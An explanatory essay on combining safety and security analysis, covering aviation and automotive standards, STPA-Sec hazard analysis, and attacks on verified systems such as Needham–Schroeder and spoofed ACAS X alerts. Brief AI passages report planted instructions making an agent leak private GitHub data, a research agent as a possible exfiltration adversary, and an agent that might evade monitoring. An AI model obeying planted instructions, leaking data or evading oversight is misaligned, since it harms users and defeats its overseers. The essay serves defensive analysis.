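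Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lists three industry documents on security, DO-326, DO-355 and DO-356, as related reading. The first, since revised as DO-326A, sets out a security process that runs alongside the safety assessment. There is no general cybersecurity rule for aircraft designs, so the FAA writes "special conditions" for individual designs with unusual features such as onboard computer networks. According to *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, the manufacturer then submits a risk assessment, FAA engineers review it, and tests must show that the protections work.

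In August 2024 the FAA proposed to replace this case-by-case practice with a rule against intentional unauthorised electronic interactions that could create safety hazards. The proposed rule takes its list of bad outcomes from safety analysis and adds deliberate interference as a new cause. The blog Chemical Facility Security News (2026) reported that by the start of June 2026 the FAA had not sent a final version to the White House budget office for approval. In July the GAO still described the rule as a proposal.

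### Cars and industrial machinery

The car industry has separate standards for safety and security. ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electronics malfunction. Engineers grade each hazard by how badly people would be hurt, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction matters, and how well the driver could cope. ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers cybersecurity. Engineers again grade the harm, but they consider how difficult the attack would be instead of how often the dangerous situation arises. Under one of the standard's methods, they estimate the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attacker would need.

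Two teams may therefore study the same loss of braking and produce two grades that nobody can add together, though the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 requires carmakers to maintain communication between the teams.

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic control systems from which ISO 26262 derives, covers attackers more fully. Its 2010 edition requires engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised action, along with faults and foreseeable misuse, when identifying hazards. If such action is reasonably foreseeable, they should carry out a security threat analysis, for which the standard refers them to other documents. The list of hazards therefore includes attackers, but a different group of specialists deals with them.

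### The case for separation

Safety and security are still analysed separately mainly for the reason Rasmussen's team gave. A valve sticks at the same rate whether or not anyone publishes that rate, so an analyst can use the failure rates of parts to estimate the risk of an accident that has never happened. The NRC study reports that its estimates for whole systems closely matched experience wherever measurements existed. A saboteur, however, can read the fault tree and look for the easiest way to cause the accident. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, make the same contrast for AI. Accidental risks stay fairly stable once analysts have identified them, while attackers keep changing their methods, so past data are less useful for predicting what attackers will do next.

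Secrecy is another reason to analyse safety and security separately. Qi and colleagues note that when the United States considered sharing nuclear expertise with other countries, safety techniques were often easier to share than security techniques, which could reveal weaknesses in its own systems. A combined analysis might have to be kept entirely secret, which would prevent outsiders from checking the part about accidents. The draft of the *Reactor Safety Study* drew about 90 letters of comment, which would have been very unlikely if it had explained how to cause a core melt deliberately.

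Information about attackers also goes out of date sooner. An analysis of how a hydraulic pump wears out may hold for as long as the aircraft flies, but an analysis of the aircraft's computer network can become obsolete when someone publishes a new attack technique. The FAA therefore requires airlines to run a network security programme for some aircraft after delivery, with access controls and incident response plans.

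Finally, safety and security work require different people. Few are expert in both aviation safety, which depends on engineering standards and operating procedures, and aviation security, which depends on passenger screening, cockpit locks and armed officers.

These are good reasons for having two teams and two documents, but the argument from frequencies proves less than people sometimes think. Nobody can estimate the probability of sabotage, which is a good reason to leave it out of a calculated probability but not out of a nondeterministic environment model. Someone who proves that the barriers are down for every listed behaviour of the trains can add "the cable is cut" to the list without knowing how often people cut cables.

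### What separation costs

The train hits the car in the same way whether the sensor corroded or someone disabled it with bolt cutters. Separate safety and security teams may therefore study the same accident twice, or each may assume that the other has dealt with it. They may also undo each other's work.

Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019), in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, repeat a classification of how safety and security measures can interact. One may depend on the other, or they may reinforce each other, conflict or be independent. The usual example of a conflict is a door that must open in a fire but stay shut to intruders. Cockpit doors present a similar conflict. After the hijackings of September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that people in the cabin can't force. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used one to lock out the captain and flew the aircraft into a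 mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The door had an emergency code in case the pilots became incapacitated, but a person inside could override it, so that a hijacker who forced the crew to reveal the code could still be kept out.

Even a short delay can also create a conflict. Suppose the security team for the level crossing makes the controller check every sensor report for forgery, and the check takes up to three seconds on a poor line. The safety proof leaves no room for this delay, because the fastest train takes 30 seconds to reach the crossing, and the controller and barriers already use 20 and 10 of them. The check would stop a forger but invalidate the proof, and neither team would notice without reading the other's work.

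The order of the analyses may also matter. Torkildson and colleagues examined a three-metre model of an autonomous cargo ship, first with a standard safety hazard analysis and then with its security extension, STPA-Sec. When they later began with security, they found more communication links whose compromise could lead to unsafe steering or speed commands. The first approach had started from a diagram of how the ship is controlled, which made it easy to overlook channels such as a 4G connection. This is weak evidence, because it concerns one ship and the researchers already knew the ship from their first analysis. But the explanation is plausible, because a team that works from an existing diagram is likely to miss what the diagram leaves out.

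Separate rules for safety and security can also leave attackers out. Makers of medical devices in the United States already had to manage safety risks. Qi and colleagues recount that the Food and Drug Administration still issued guidance in 2014 to make sure manufacturers explicitly considered cybersecurity, and that Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring them to.

### Can an intelligent opponent have a probability?

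The separation would be harder to defend if analysts could assign usable probabilities to attackers' actions. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security tried to do this for bioterrorism. It ranked biological agents using an event tree that included the terrorists' decisions, such as which agent to use. Experts supplied the probabilities. A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the work in 2008 and objected that terrorists choose after looking at the defences. It wanted models that calculate the probabilities of the terrorists' choices instead of assuming them.

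Cox (2008) criticised the formula behind much work of this kind, which multiplies threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that an attack succeeds) and consequence. Among other objections, he argued that multiplying averages gives the wrong answer when the quantities are related. Suppose a saboteur attacks a signal box on half of all nights, the box is unguarded on half of all nights, and an attack succeeds exactly when the box is unguarded. The formula predicts success on a quarter of nights. With the same threat and vulnerability, a saboteur who can see whether the guard is there succeeds on half of all nights, and one who mistakes the guarded nights for the unguarded ones never succeeds.

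In 2010, Ezell and colleagues defended event trees as a way of breaking an attack into steps that experts can judge. The experts can account for the attacker's intelligence in their estimates, but those estimates then apply only to the defences they had in mind, and most such studies are done to decide which defences to build.

*Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) shows how to calculate the way the probability of each attack changes with the defences. The analyst works for the defender and models the attacker's decision problem. Since the attacker's aims and beliefs are uncertain, the analyst assigns probability distributions to them, draws many simulated attackers from those distributions, and works out what each would do against a given defence. The share of simulated attackers who choose a target estimates the probability that the real attacker will choose it.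 The analyst repeats this for each defence and picks the one with the lowest expected loss.

For example, suppose a saboteur will attack one of two railway crossings, A or B. The analyst puts the saboteur's gain from wrecking a train at B at 4. The gain at A could be anything from 0 to 10, with all values equally likely. If neither crossing has a guard, the saboteur prefers A whenever the gain there exceeds 4, so the probability of an attack on A is 60%. If a guard halves the chance of success at A, the gain there has to exceed 8 for the saboteur to prefer it. The probability of an attack on A then falls to 20%, and the probability of an attack on B rises from 40% to 80%. An event tree with fixed probabilities would still put the probability of an attack on B at 40%.

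This answers the committee's objection about fixed probabilities, but the results are only as reliable as the analyst's guesses about what the attacker wants. The example also assumes that there will be an attack. These figures can help someone decide where to put a guard, as the 1986 sabotage estimates helped to rank reactor designs. But they can't support a claim that an attack will succeed less than once in a billion hours, and adding them to a measured failure rate would produce a number that looks far more reliable than it is.

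### The same split in AI

AI research has inherited the division. Qi and colleagues point to a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning-enabled systems that explicitly excluded research on "securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries", while the US defence research agency DARPA funded such research separately. They also counted words in a technical report on Meta's Llama 2 language models. "Safety" appears 299 times, and "security" appears five times, never in connection with attacks on the model. A word count is a crude measure, because a report can discuss attacks without using the word "security". But Qi and colleagues also say that such reports seldom discuss the models' vulnerability to attack systematically.

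The two fields also work on different mathematical problems. Safety researchers typically minimise a model's average loss over a fixed collection of cases, whereas security researchers minimise the largest loss an adversary could cause. Training a classifier on deliberately misleading inputs makes it harder to fool but can make it less accurate on ordinary ones. Conversely, a hidden watermark in AI-generated text helps to identify the output of people who make no effort to disguise it, even though a determined person can remove the watermark. Similarly, a filter that attackers can bypass may still prevent many accidents. Qi and colleagues therefore recommend judging a measure separately against ordinary users and against attackers.

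In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) want to sharpen the boundary. They define AI safety as avoiding unintended harm in environments that may be complex and unpredictable but are not adversarial, and AI security as resilience against intentional attacks. They illustrate the difference with two ways of protecting a message. A checksum, a number computed from the message, reveals accidental corruption, but a forger can compute a new one. A message authentication code also depends on a secret key, so a forger without the key can't produce a valid one.

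Under this definition, a proof whose environment model contains no attackers is a valid proof of AI safety, but much of its audience will understand "safety" differently. As Lin and colleagues acknowledge, the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use among the risks that AI safety should prevent. Qi and colleagues describe how the ambiguity could affect a law. Academics might call for "AI safety" rules and mean them to cover attackers, while officials used to the older distinction write rules that don't. In Chinese and Russian, a single word means both safety and security, which makes misunderstandings likely in international negotiations too.

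Intent is also an awkward dividing line for a safety proof. The speeding train company intends no harm, so its trains are a safety matter under Lin and colleagues' definition. But accident records from before the company discovered that nobody checks would mislead an analyst about the company, just as past records would about a saboteur. Qi and colleagues mention a similar grey area, in which ordinary users feed an AI system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun. For someone building an environment model, whether a party's behaviour responds to the system matters more than whether the party means harm.

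### When leaving attackers out is legitimate

A safety proof may reasonably leave attackers out if three conditions hold. The first is that the exclusion is stated wherever the result is. The *Reactor Safety Study* stated it in the main report but not in the summary's account of what the study had covered. For a proof, the certificate should list the assumptions that an attacker could break, such as "every sensor report is genuine", because a general remark that security is out of scope does not identify them.

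The second condition is that another analysis covers attackers for the same system and the same harmful outcomes. A research programme on attacks elsewhere does not meet this condition, and neither does a security review that covers only data theft when the danger is a collision. The FAA's special conditions come close to meeting it for the aircraft they apply to, because they require a risk assessment of that design.

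Somebody also has to combine the two results. This is the easiest condition for organisations to neglect, because it falls outside both teams' ordinary work. In US aviation, the FAA focuses mainly on safety and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) on security. The two agencies coordinate on cyber risks through a joint group whose charter sets out who does what. But the GAO found that the TSA's 2018 cybersecurity plan does not identify the offices responsible for carrying it out.

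To combine the results, the safety team gives the security team each assumption that an attacker could break, and the security team has to show that the attackers in its threat model can't break it. If those attackers can break it, the system has to change. The security team then gives the safety team its countermeasures, and the safety team repeats the proof with them included.

At the crossing, the engineers would learn from the first exchange that anyone with bolt cutters can silence the sensor. They could make the sensor send a signal every second and have the controller treat two seconds of silence as an approaching train. The controller must then order the barriers down within 18 seconds instead of 20, because detecting the silence takes two seconds. To stop a saboteur from replaying old signals, the engineers would add time stamps and authentication codes, and any time spent checking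 those would also come out of the 18 seconds. If the new proof succeeds, someone who cuts the cable can hold up traffic but can't leave the barriers open in front of a train.

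## What does security-oriented hazard analysis add?

An engineer can add an event, such as a cut cable, to an environment model only after someone has thought of it. Hazard analysis is a systematic search for such events. One widely used method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. Its extension, STPA-Sec, also covers deliberate interference.

Older methods such as fault trees mostly look for parts that fail. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes accidents in which every part worked as specified. On one airliner, software blocked the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after touchdown, until signs such as spinning wheels showed that it had landed. On a very wet runway, the wheels slid instead of spinning normally, so the pilots couldn't use the reversers and the aircraft ran off the end. STPA therefore looks for commands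 that would be unsafe in some situation, whether or not anything has broken.

### The four steps on a local power grid

Suppose an AI agent manages a village's power supply. A single line connects the village to the national grid and can safely carry 10 megawatts (MW). The homes draw up to 9 MW. A battery draws another 3 MW while it charges, and it keeps the village clinic running if the line fails. A meter reports the homes' demand every minute, and the agent then decides whether to charge the battery for the next minute.

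Analysts first list the losses, which are outcomes that the people affected would find unacceptable. Here the losses are deaths or injuries from a fire on the line or a power cut at the clinic. Analysts then list the hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. One hazard is that the line carries more than 10 MW, and another is that the battery holds too little energy to run the clinic during a power cut. A storm is not a hazard in this sense, because the designers cannot control it. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, such as "the line never carries more than 10 MW", which can serve as the safety specification Φ in a proof.

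The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what sends commands and what information comes back. The agent sends commands to the battery, the meter sends data to the agent, and a human operator can switch the agent off. Each controller has a process model, its internal picture of the thing it controls, which for the agent includes the homes' current demand.

The third step is to check every order in the diagram for unsafe control actions. STPA lists four ways an order can be unsafe.

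| Problem with the order to charge | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Not given when needed | The battery stays nearly empty before a forecast storm |
| Given when dangerous | The battery charges while the homes draw more than 7 MW |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | Charging starts an hour before the storm, too late to fill the battery |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Charging continues after demand rises past 7 MW |

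Analysts must state in every entry the situation that makes the order unsafe. They also keep an entry even if a safeguard would probably prevent the harm, because Leveson and Thomas regard STPA as a worst-case method. STPA therefore suits a nondeterministic environment model, which also leaves out how likely each move is.

In the fourth step, analysts work backwards from each unsafe control action to the scenarios that could cause it. The controller may have failed, its decision rule may be flawed, or its model of the system may be wrong. Analysts also consider why a correct command might not be carried out, for example because the battery's switch jams.

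An order to charge while the homes draw more than 7 MW could have an accidental cause, such as a stale meter reading. If the meter's radio link drops out for ten minutes, the agent might keep using the last reading, 6.8 MW, while demand rises to 7.7 MW. Charging would then bring the load on the line to 10.7 MW.

### What changes in STPA-Sec

Security analysts often start with threats, asking who might attack and how they might get in. In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) proposed starting with the losses to be prevented and the vulnerable states that lead to them, then turning to threats. Their method, STPA-Sec, keeps the four steps of STPA but replaces hazards with vulnerabilities. On the village grid, an analyst would start with an overloaded line, rather than a list of known attacks on meters, and ask how someone could cause the overload.

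Yu et al. (2021) explain in *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* that starting with threats works well against known attacks but less well for new kinds of system, which have little history of attacks to learn from. They compare security-oriented hazard analysis to strengthening a castle's walls without caring who the enemy is. The comparison also suggests a weakness, since how strong the walls must be depends on the enemy's weapons.

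For the fourth step, the handbook adds questions about adversaries at each point in the control loop. Could someone forge, alter, block or read the information there, or introduce a flaw into the decision rule? An attacker might introduce such a flaw into an AI agent by tampering with its training data.

An attacker can also cause the same unsafe control action on the village grid by sending the agent a forged reading of 4 MW while the homes are drawing 9 MW. The agent then charges the battery, and the load on the line rises to 12 MW.

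### From scenarios to the environment model

Let d(t) be the homes' demand at minute t and r(t) the reading the agent uses. A modeller who has not considered these scenarios might set r(t) = d(t). Suppose records also show that demand never rises by more than 0.1 MW in a minute. A verified filter could then allow the agent to charge the battery only if the reading is at most 6.9 MW. The line would carry at most 6.9 + 0.1 + 3 = 10 MW during the next minute, so the proof succeeds.

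To include the accidental cause, the modeller lets the reading be up to ten minutes old:

r(t) ∈ {d(t), d(t − 1), …, d(t − 10)}.

Demand may now be 1 MW higher than the reading, so the proof fails. Lowering the filter's limit from 6.9 to 5.9 MW fixes the proof, provided the filter also rejects readings more than ten minutes old.

To include the deliberate cause, the modeller lets r(t) take any value from 0 to 9, whatever d(t) is. Now no limit on the reading works, because an attacker can always send a lower number while the homes draw 9 MW. The filter could forbid charging altogether, but then the battery would run down and the clinic would have no backup.

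The engineers therefore have to change the system. Suppose the meter adds a time stamp and an authentication code to each reading, as the sensor at the level crossing does. An attacker without the secret key can then only delay or block readings. Any reading the filter accepts is genuine and at most ten minutes old, so the proof for stale readings covers this attacker too.

If the countermeasure makes the filter forbid charging whenever it has no recent reading, an attacker can leave the battery empty by jamming the radio link for a day before a storm. A random fault would seldom last that long just then. The analysts' table already lists this danger under "not given when needed", but they also have to look for deliberate causes there.

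The proof also relies on the threat model's assumption that the attacker has no key and can't reach the meter. Someone who rewires the meter to measure only half the homes could make it send false readings with valid codes.

Some researchers have combined the two kinds of analysis. *A formal methodology, based on STPA and leveraging Event-B*, a paper on critical infrastructure, pairs a modified form of STPA with a model of the adversary. Event-B is a language for describing a system as a set of events and proving that none of them breaks a stated requirement.

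It makes no difference to the verifier whether a damaged cable or an intruder produced a false reading. Procter and colleagues used this idea in a method called SAFE, in which analysts list the ways an input can be wrong and disregard the causes. In *A Novel System-Theoretic Matrix-Based Approach to Analysing Safety and Security* (2021), Liew, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues object that knowing the causes can save money. If nobody can reach a cable to inject messages, a more reliable cable may be cheaper than a device that filters out false messages. Knowing the causes also helps the modeller decide which false readings to allow in the model. A radio fault can delay a reading by ten minutes, but it is unlikely to turn 9 MW into a plausible 4 MW.

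### Criticisms and extensions

Altawairqi and Maarek (2019), in *Exploring the Modeling of Attack Strategies for STPA*, criticise STPA and STPA-Sec for giving analysts little help in working out what attackers want and can do. They add attack-defence trees, diagrams that break an attacker's goal into steps and show which defences block them. The top of the tree contains the attacker's aims, the middle shows how to interfere with each part of a control loop, and the bottom lists weaknesses in particular components. Each tree can also have a profile of the attacker's skills and methods.

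Their example is a cyberattack on a German steel mill, reported in 2014. The attackers used a deceptive email to enter the plant's network, moved from there to the production network, and stopped operators from shutting down a blast furnace properly. An ordinary STPA of such a furnace shows that letting in hot air while the cooling-water pump is off would be unsafe. The tree adds the steps an intruder could take to cause this.

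On the village grid, profiles would distinguish a resident who can reach one meter from a group that controls the utility's network. This keeps the list of moves manageable, but if analysts underestimate the attacker in a profile, the environment model again becomes too favourable. Altawairqi and Maarek therefore advise analysts to organise their work with profiles but not to rule out more capable attackers.

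Another criticism is that STPA-Sec neglects losses unrelated to safety, especially breaches of confidentiality. Yu et al. give two reasons. Analysts study what a command does, such as increasing the flow of cooling water, but may ignore the channel that carries it. They may also leave out data that are not used for control. In a system for updating a car's software, they would consider whether the car might accept an illegitimate request, but could miss someone eavesdropping.

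The village's meter readings have the same weakness, because a burglar could use them to learn when people are away. Adding "an outsider reads the messages" to the environment model would not reveal the problem, since eavesdropping doesn't change the load on the line. The specification must also require the readings to stay secret.

Yu et al. propose STPA-DFSec, a version of STPA in which analysts diagram how data, rather than commands, move through the system. They then look for ways each data flow or processing step could be insecure. *STPA-SafeSec* (Friedberg, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2017) instead combines safety and security in one analysis. Analysts add a diagram of physical components, such as network devices, to the control structure and mark which constraints an attack on each component could break. They can then examine the most critical components in detail.

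Reviewers disagree about how far STPA-SafeSec fixes the problem. Yu et al. credit it with covering security issues unrelated to safety, while Liew and colleagues point out that it covers data integrity and availability but not confidentiality. Their own method therefore adds STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist of threats that includes information disclosure. They tested it on a cloud-based system that monitors and controls home batteries.

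The criticism about confidentiality applies less to the 2018 handbook, because it lists leaks of sensitive information among possible losses and tells analysts to ask whether an adversary could read the feedback. But an analyst who starts from a diagram of orders may still overlook data that no order depends on.

### Do these methods find more than others?

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. They refer readers to workshop presentations for details. Since Leveson developed the method, independent comparisons would be more convincing.

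Yu et al. analysed the same digital car-key system with STPA-Sec and with their data-flow version, and concluded that the latter identified information problems more directly. But they had designed it for that purpose, and the first analysis may have informed the second, as in the cargo-ship study.

Counting scenarios would not settle how much security-oriented hazard analysis adds, because analysts may divide the same dangers differently. One may write "the meter reading is wrong" as a single scenario, while another lists a stale reading, a forged one and a broken sensor separately. A longer list may show that a method prompts people to write more, but not what share of the real dangers they have found.

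A more informative test is whether analysts can find the cause of an accident they have not heard about. Leveson and Thomas say that in some such cases only STPA found the cause. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects that, if the analysis had been done earlier, could have been fixed in time to probably prevent at least four major incidents. The pilot concerned service reliability, so it provides little evidence about attacks. A similar test for STPA-Sec would be to have skilled attackers attack a system and check whether the analysts had listed the attacks that succeeded.

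### Applications to AI systems

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) proposes using language models to help apply STPA to software that contains machine learning. STPA takes a lot of work and expertise, so engineers have mainly used it for systems such as aircraft, where accidents can kill people.

Most of the recent applications to AI agents cover attackers only in part. Mylius examined an AI company that uses a language-model agent for research without knowing whether it can trust the agent, which might send confidential code outside the company. The analysis covers the AI itself as the adversary, but not outside attackers. Mylius also found a danger from people who intend no harm. Staff might notice an attempted leak but delay shutting the agent down because of commercial pressure, while the security team lacks the authority to insist. An earlier safety argument for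 the same scenario, which was not meant to be complete, had not made such factors explicit.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies a generic AI company whose software engineers use a coding agent. Working from public documents, Carlucci and colleagues listed six losses and eight hazards. One unsafe control action is ordering the agent to stop only after it has done harm, perhaps because the company's decision procedure is slow or a warning is stuck in a queue. They also used FRAM, a method that examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm. FRAM assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption would fail if the agent adapted its behaviour to evade monitoring.

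*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) combines hazard analysis with a formal check. In its example, an agent that can read a calendar, change events and send emails moves a work meeting that clashes with a medical appointment, then tells the user's colleagues what the appointment is for. Using an adapted form of the hazard analysis method STPA, the researchers derived a rule that an email must not contain details that are private from its recipient. They modelled the agent's tools and messages in the language Alloy and checked every sequence of events up to a fixed length. Without the rule, the checker quickly found leaks. With the rule and related safeguards, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people.

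This example has no attacker, although Doshi and colleagues mention a real case in which planted instructions made an agent publish private data from the code-hosting site GitHub. Their rule would also stop a leak caused this way, because it blocks private data regardless of why the agent tries to send it. But the rule relies on tools to label data as private or public, and someone who controls a tool could label private data as public, much as someone with the key could forge a meter reading. The researchers accept that an open market for tools would need further ways to establish that labels are trustworthy.

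*SAMD* (2026) focuses on attackers and describes a tool for finding ways to feed false data to medical devices that use machine learning. The tool builds on STPA-Sec and automates part of the search for scenarios. According to the paper's review, earlier tools relied heavily on what their users already knew about security weaknesses.

Other work extends STPA to different parts of AI development. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the steps to controllers that learn by trial and error, which may develop unsafe behaviour during training that nobody specified. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that carry out hazard analysis. It treats the language model, the software that checks its output and the engineer on call as controllers, and derives 29 rules for the tool and the people and systems around it.

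### No probabilities and no complete list

STPA does not estimate how likely a scenario is. Leveson and Thomas consider this an advantage early in a project, because they have seen engineers dismiss hazards as extremely unlikely when there were plausible ways for them to occur. Carlucci and colleagues also decline to rank their findings, since they lack data on how often the relevant events happen and don't want to imply false precision. Calculating the overall risk would require likelihood estimates, though a nondeterministic proof does not need them.

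Analysts also cannot prove that they have found every scenario. Leveson and Thomas call the list of four ways in which an order can be unsafe "provably complete", but there is no such proof for the situations and causes that analysts put under each one. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different control structures and find different hazards from the same documents. They used a language model to suggest scenarios, which they describe as candidates, not a complete list.

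On the village grid, the analysts might consider every way to interfere with the meter and still miss an attacker who changes the demand. Suppose someone gains control of 1,000 internet-connected water heaters that use 2 kilowatts each. The meter correctly reports 5.8 MW and the filter allows the battery to charge. The attacker then switches on all the heaters, which raises demand to 7.8 MW and the load on the line to 10.8 MW. The handbook tells analysts to ask how an adversary could interfere with the process being controlled, but they still have to think of the heaters themselves. If they don't, the environment model will still assume that demand never rises by more than 0.1 MW in a minute, and the proof will remain valid without covering this attack.

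## What has happened when verified or highly reliable systems met real attackers?

The water-heater attack is invented, but attackers and testers have targeted several real systems that came with proofs. Such a system may fail because its environment model has no attacker, gives the attacker too few moves, or omits the channel an attack arrives by, such as a forged sensor reading. These gaps in the model make a proof overstate safety in the way described so far. The system may also fail because of a bug in unverified code, which is a different problem because the proof never covered that code.

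We know about these cases because someone published an attack or a funder organised a test. Researchers seldom write papers about verified systems that run for years without incident, so these cases show how attackers get past a proof but not how often. In the cases with a proof, no one broke a correctly proved property while the proof's assumptions held.

### A dishonest user of the Needham–Schroeder protocol

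In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two users of a computer network make sure of each other's identity. Each user has a public key, with which anybody can encrypt a message to that user, and a secret key that decrypts it. If both users already know each other's public keys, the protocol needs three messages:

1. Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh random number Nₐ, encrypted for Bob.
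2. Bob sends Alice Nₐ and a random number of his own, N_b, encrypted for Alice.
3. Alice sends N_b back, encrypted for Bob.

Only Bob can read message 1 and only Alice can read message 2, so each seems to have shown who they are.

Needham later worked with Burrows and Abadi on a logic for proving things about such protocols. *A Logic of Authentication* gives rules for working out what each party is entitled to believe after each message. If Alice receives a message encrypted with a key that only she and Bob know, she may conclude that Bob once sent it. If it also contains a number she has just invented, Bob must have sent it recently, and she may conclude that he still believes what it says. These rules suit honest users. According to the paper's introduction, the logic allows for hostile intruders but does not try to deal with untrustworthy participants in the protocol.

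Lowe dropped that restriction in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*. FDR is a program that searches a model of a system for a run that violates a specification. Lowe's model included an intruder who could overhear, intercept, replay and forge messages, but could decrypt only those encrypted with the intruder's own public key. The intruder was also an ordinary user of the network, so honest users might choose to start a conversation with the intruder.

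FDR found an attack that depends on this. Suppose Alice contacts a dishonest shop. The shop decrypts her first message, encrypts the contents for her bank and sends them on as if it were Alice. The bank replies with Nₐ and N_b, encrypted for Alice. The shop can't read this reply, so it forwards it to Alice, who expects a message of exactly this form from the shop. She decrypts it and returns N_b, encrypted for the shop. The shop passes N_b to the bank, which now believes it is talking to Alice.

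The protocol had been in print for 17 years. Lowe says an earlier paper by Burrows and colleagues contained an incorrect proof of it. One could also call it a proof about honest users that people read as a proof about all users. Either way, the problem was that the logic included an attacker outside the group of users but none inside it.

Lowe fixed the protocol by adding Bob's name to message 2. Alice would then see the bank's name in a message that should have come from the shop, and stop. FDR found no attack on the new version with one initiator and one responder, each taking part once. Lowe then proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on this small one.

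Lowe notes that the proof has limits. It assumes, for example, that the intruder can't cut an encrypted message into pieces that are still validly encrypted. Cipher block chaining, a common way of encrypting long messages, sometimes allows this, and the proof does not apply in those cases.

Yatapanage and Jones (2024), in *Using Rely/Guarantee to Pinpoint Assumptions underlying Security Protocols*, reexamined the example to list every assumption that both versions make. They found that neither the original paper nor Lowe's states the protocol's overall goal. If the goal is that only the two parties should know both random numbers, even the corrected version fails to meet it, because a dishonest party can pass the numbers on. Ruling this out requires assuming that whoever receives a secret will not leak it, which no protocol can check.

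### Aircraft that do not exist

Large aircraft carry a system that tells the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The version in general use is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). The FAA has been developing its successor, ACAS X.

ACAS X chooses its advice from a large table of scores, which its designers computed from a Markov decision process. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) worked out, for each piece of advice, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows it can't come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the other aircraft. They proved these regions safe with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, and did not try to verify the table directly.

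The proof assumes that the other aircraft, called the intruder, flies in a straight line at constant speed. It also assumes that the pilot obeys within a stated delay and with at least a stated acceleration.

Jeannin and colleagues then compared the regions with the table at 648 billion combinations of position, speed and earlier advice. Their stricter test required each piece of advice to be safe by itself, and about 15 billion combinations failed it even though some other advice would have passed. A more lenient test also accepted advice that later advice could still correct. Between 32 million and 899 million combinations failed that test too, depending on how quickly and how sharply pilots were assumed to react. Not all of these failures are dangerous, because the proved conditions are stricter than necessary. Still, no one had proved ACAS X safe, because the theorem is about the regions,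 and the comparison with the table was a very thorough test, not a proof.

A model that assumes the intruder flies straight leaves out hostile or confused pilots. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) instead let a second player choose how the intruder manoeuvres. This player controls the intruder's vertical acceleration in some of their models and its horizontal direction in another, always within limits. They proved that the other aircraft's pilot can always avoid a collision if the encounter starts in a suitable region. The limits are necessary because no pilot can be sure of avoiding an aircraft that is strictly more agile.

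Cleaveland and colleagues wanted to cover two well-meaning pilots whose reactions interfere with each other, and they write that a real intruder will not try to collide. Because their model is nondeterministic, the proof also covers a malicious pilot with no extra work, as long as that pilot's aircraft stays within the limits.

Neither proof covers a false report of an aircraft that doesn't exist, because both models use the same variable, h, for the intruder's actual relative height and the height the collision avoidance system uses. Jeannin and colleagues list the assumption that positions are known exactly as a limitation of their comparison with the table, though they were thinking of inaccurate sensors. In reality, the system learns about other aircraft from unauthenticated radio messages.

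In *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020) simulated an attacker near an airport with a software-controlled radio, a 500-watt amplifier and an antenna that follows the target aircraft. When the target's system asks nearby aircraft to identify themselves, the attacker replies as an aircraft on a collision course. The attacker can claim any altitude, because the system accepts the altitude given in the reply. Distance is harder to fake, because the system calculates it from how long the reply takes. An attacker who simply answers each query therefore appears to be as far away as the transmitter really is.

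The researchers ran the official ACAS X code on 6,000 recorded flight paths around six airports, searching each path for the most disruptive attack. In 44% of runs, the system ordered the pilot to change or limit the aircraft's climb or descent. The share rose to 79% for aircraft that started and ended between 2,350 and 13,306 feet, where the attacker's geometry works best. Among the airports, Heathrow had the highest share, at 63%, and Washington Dulles the lowest, at 19%. Successful attacks moved the aircraft an average of 590 feet from its original path.

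None of these simulated attacks caused a collision, and Smith and colleagues stress that the attacker can't steer an aircraft at will. The theorem also remains true in a sense, since a pilot who obeys does avoid the false aircraft. But the model includes only one other aircraft, so it doesn't cover anything else the manoeuvre brings the pilot closer to. Repeated false alarms could also undermine the assumption that pilots obey. In an earlier simulator study, crews who thought the system was malfunctioning tended to switch it to warnings only or to standby.

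The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has confirmed that attacks of this type on TCAS work in the laboratory. Its advisory *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* (2025) describes two flaws. The first lets an attacker forge signals that make false aircraft appear on the cockpit display and may trigger instructions to the pilot. The advisory lists no remedy for it. The second lets someone posing as a ground station switch off those instructions on aircraft with older transponders. Upgrading to ACAS X or a newer transponder fixes it. CISA considered both attacks unlikely outside a laboratory and knew of no real-world cases.

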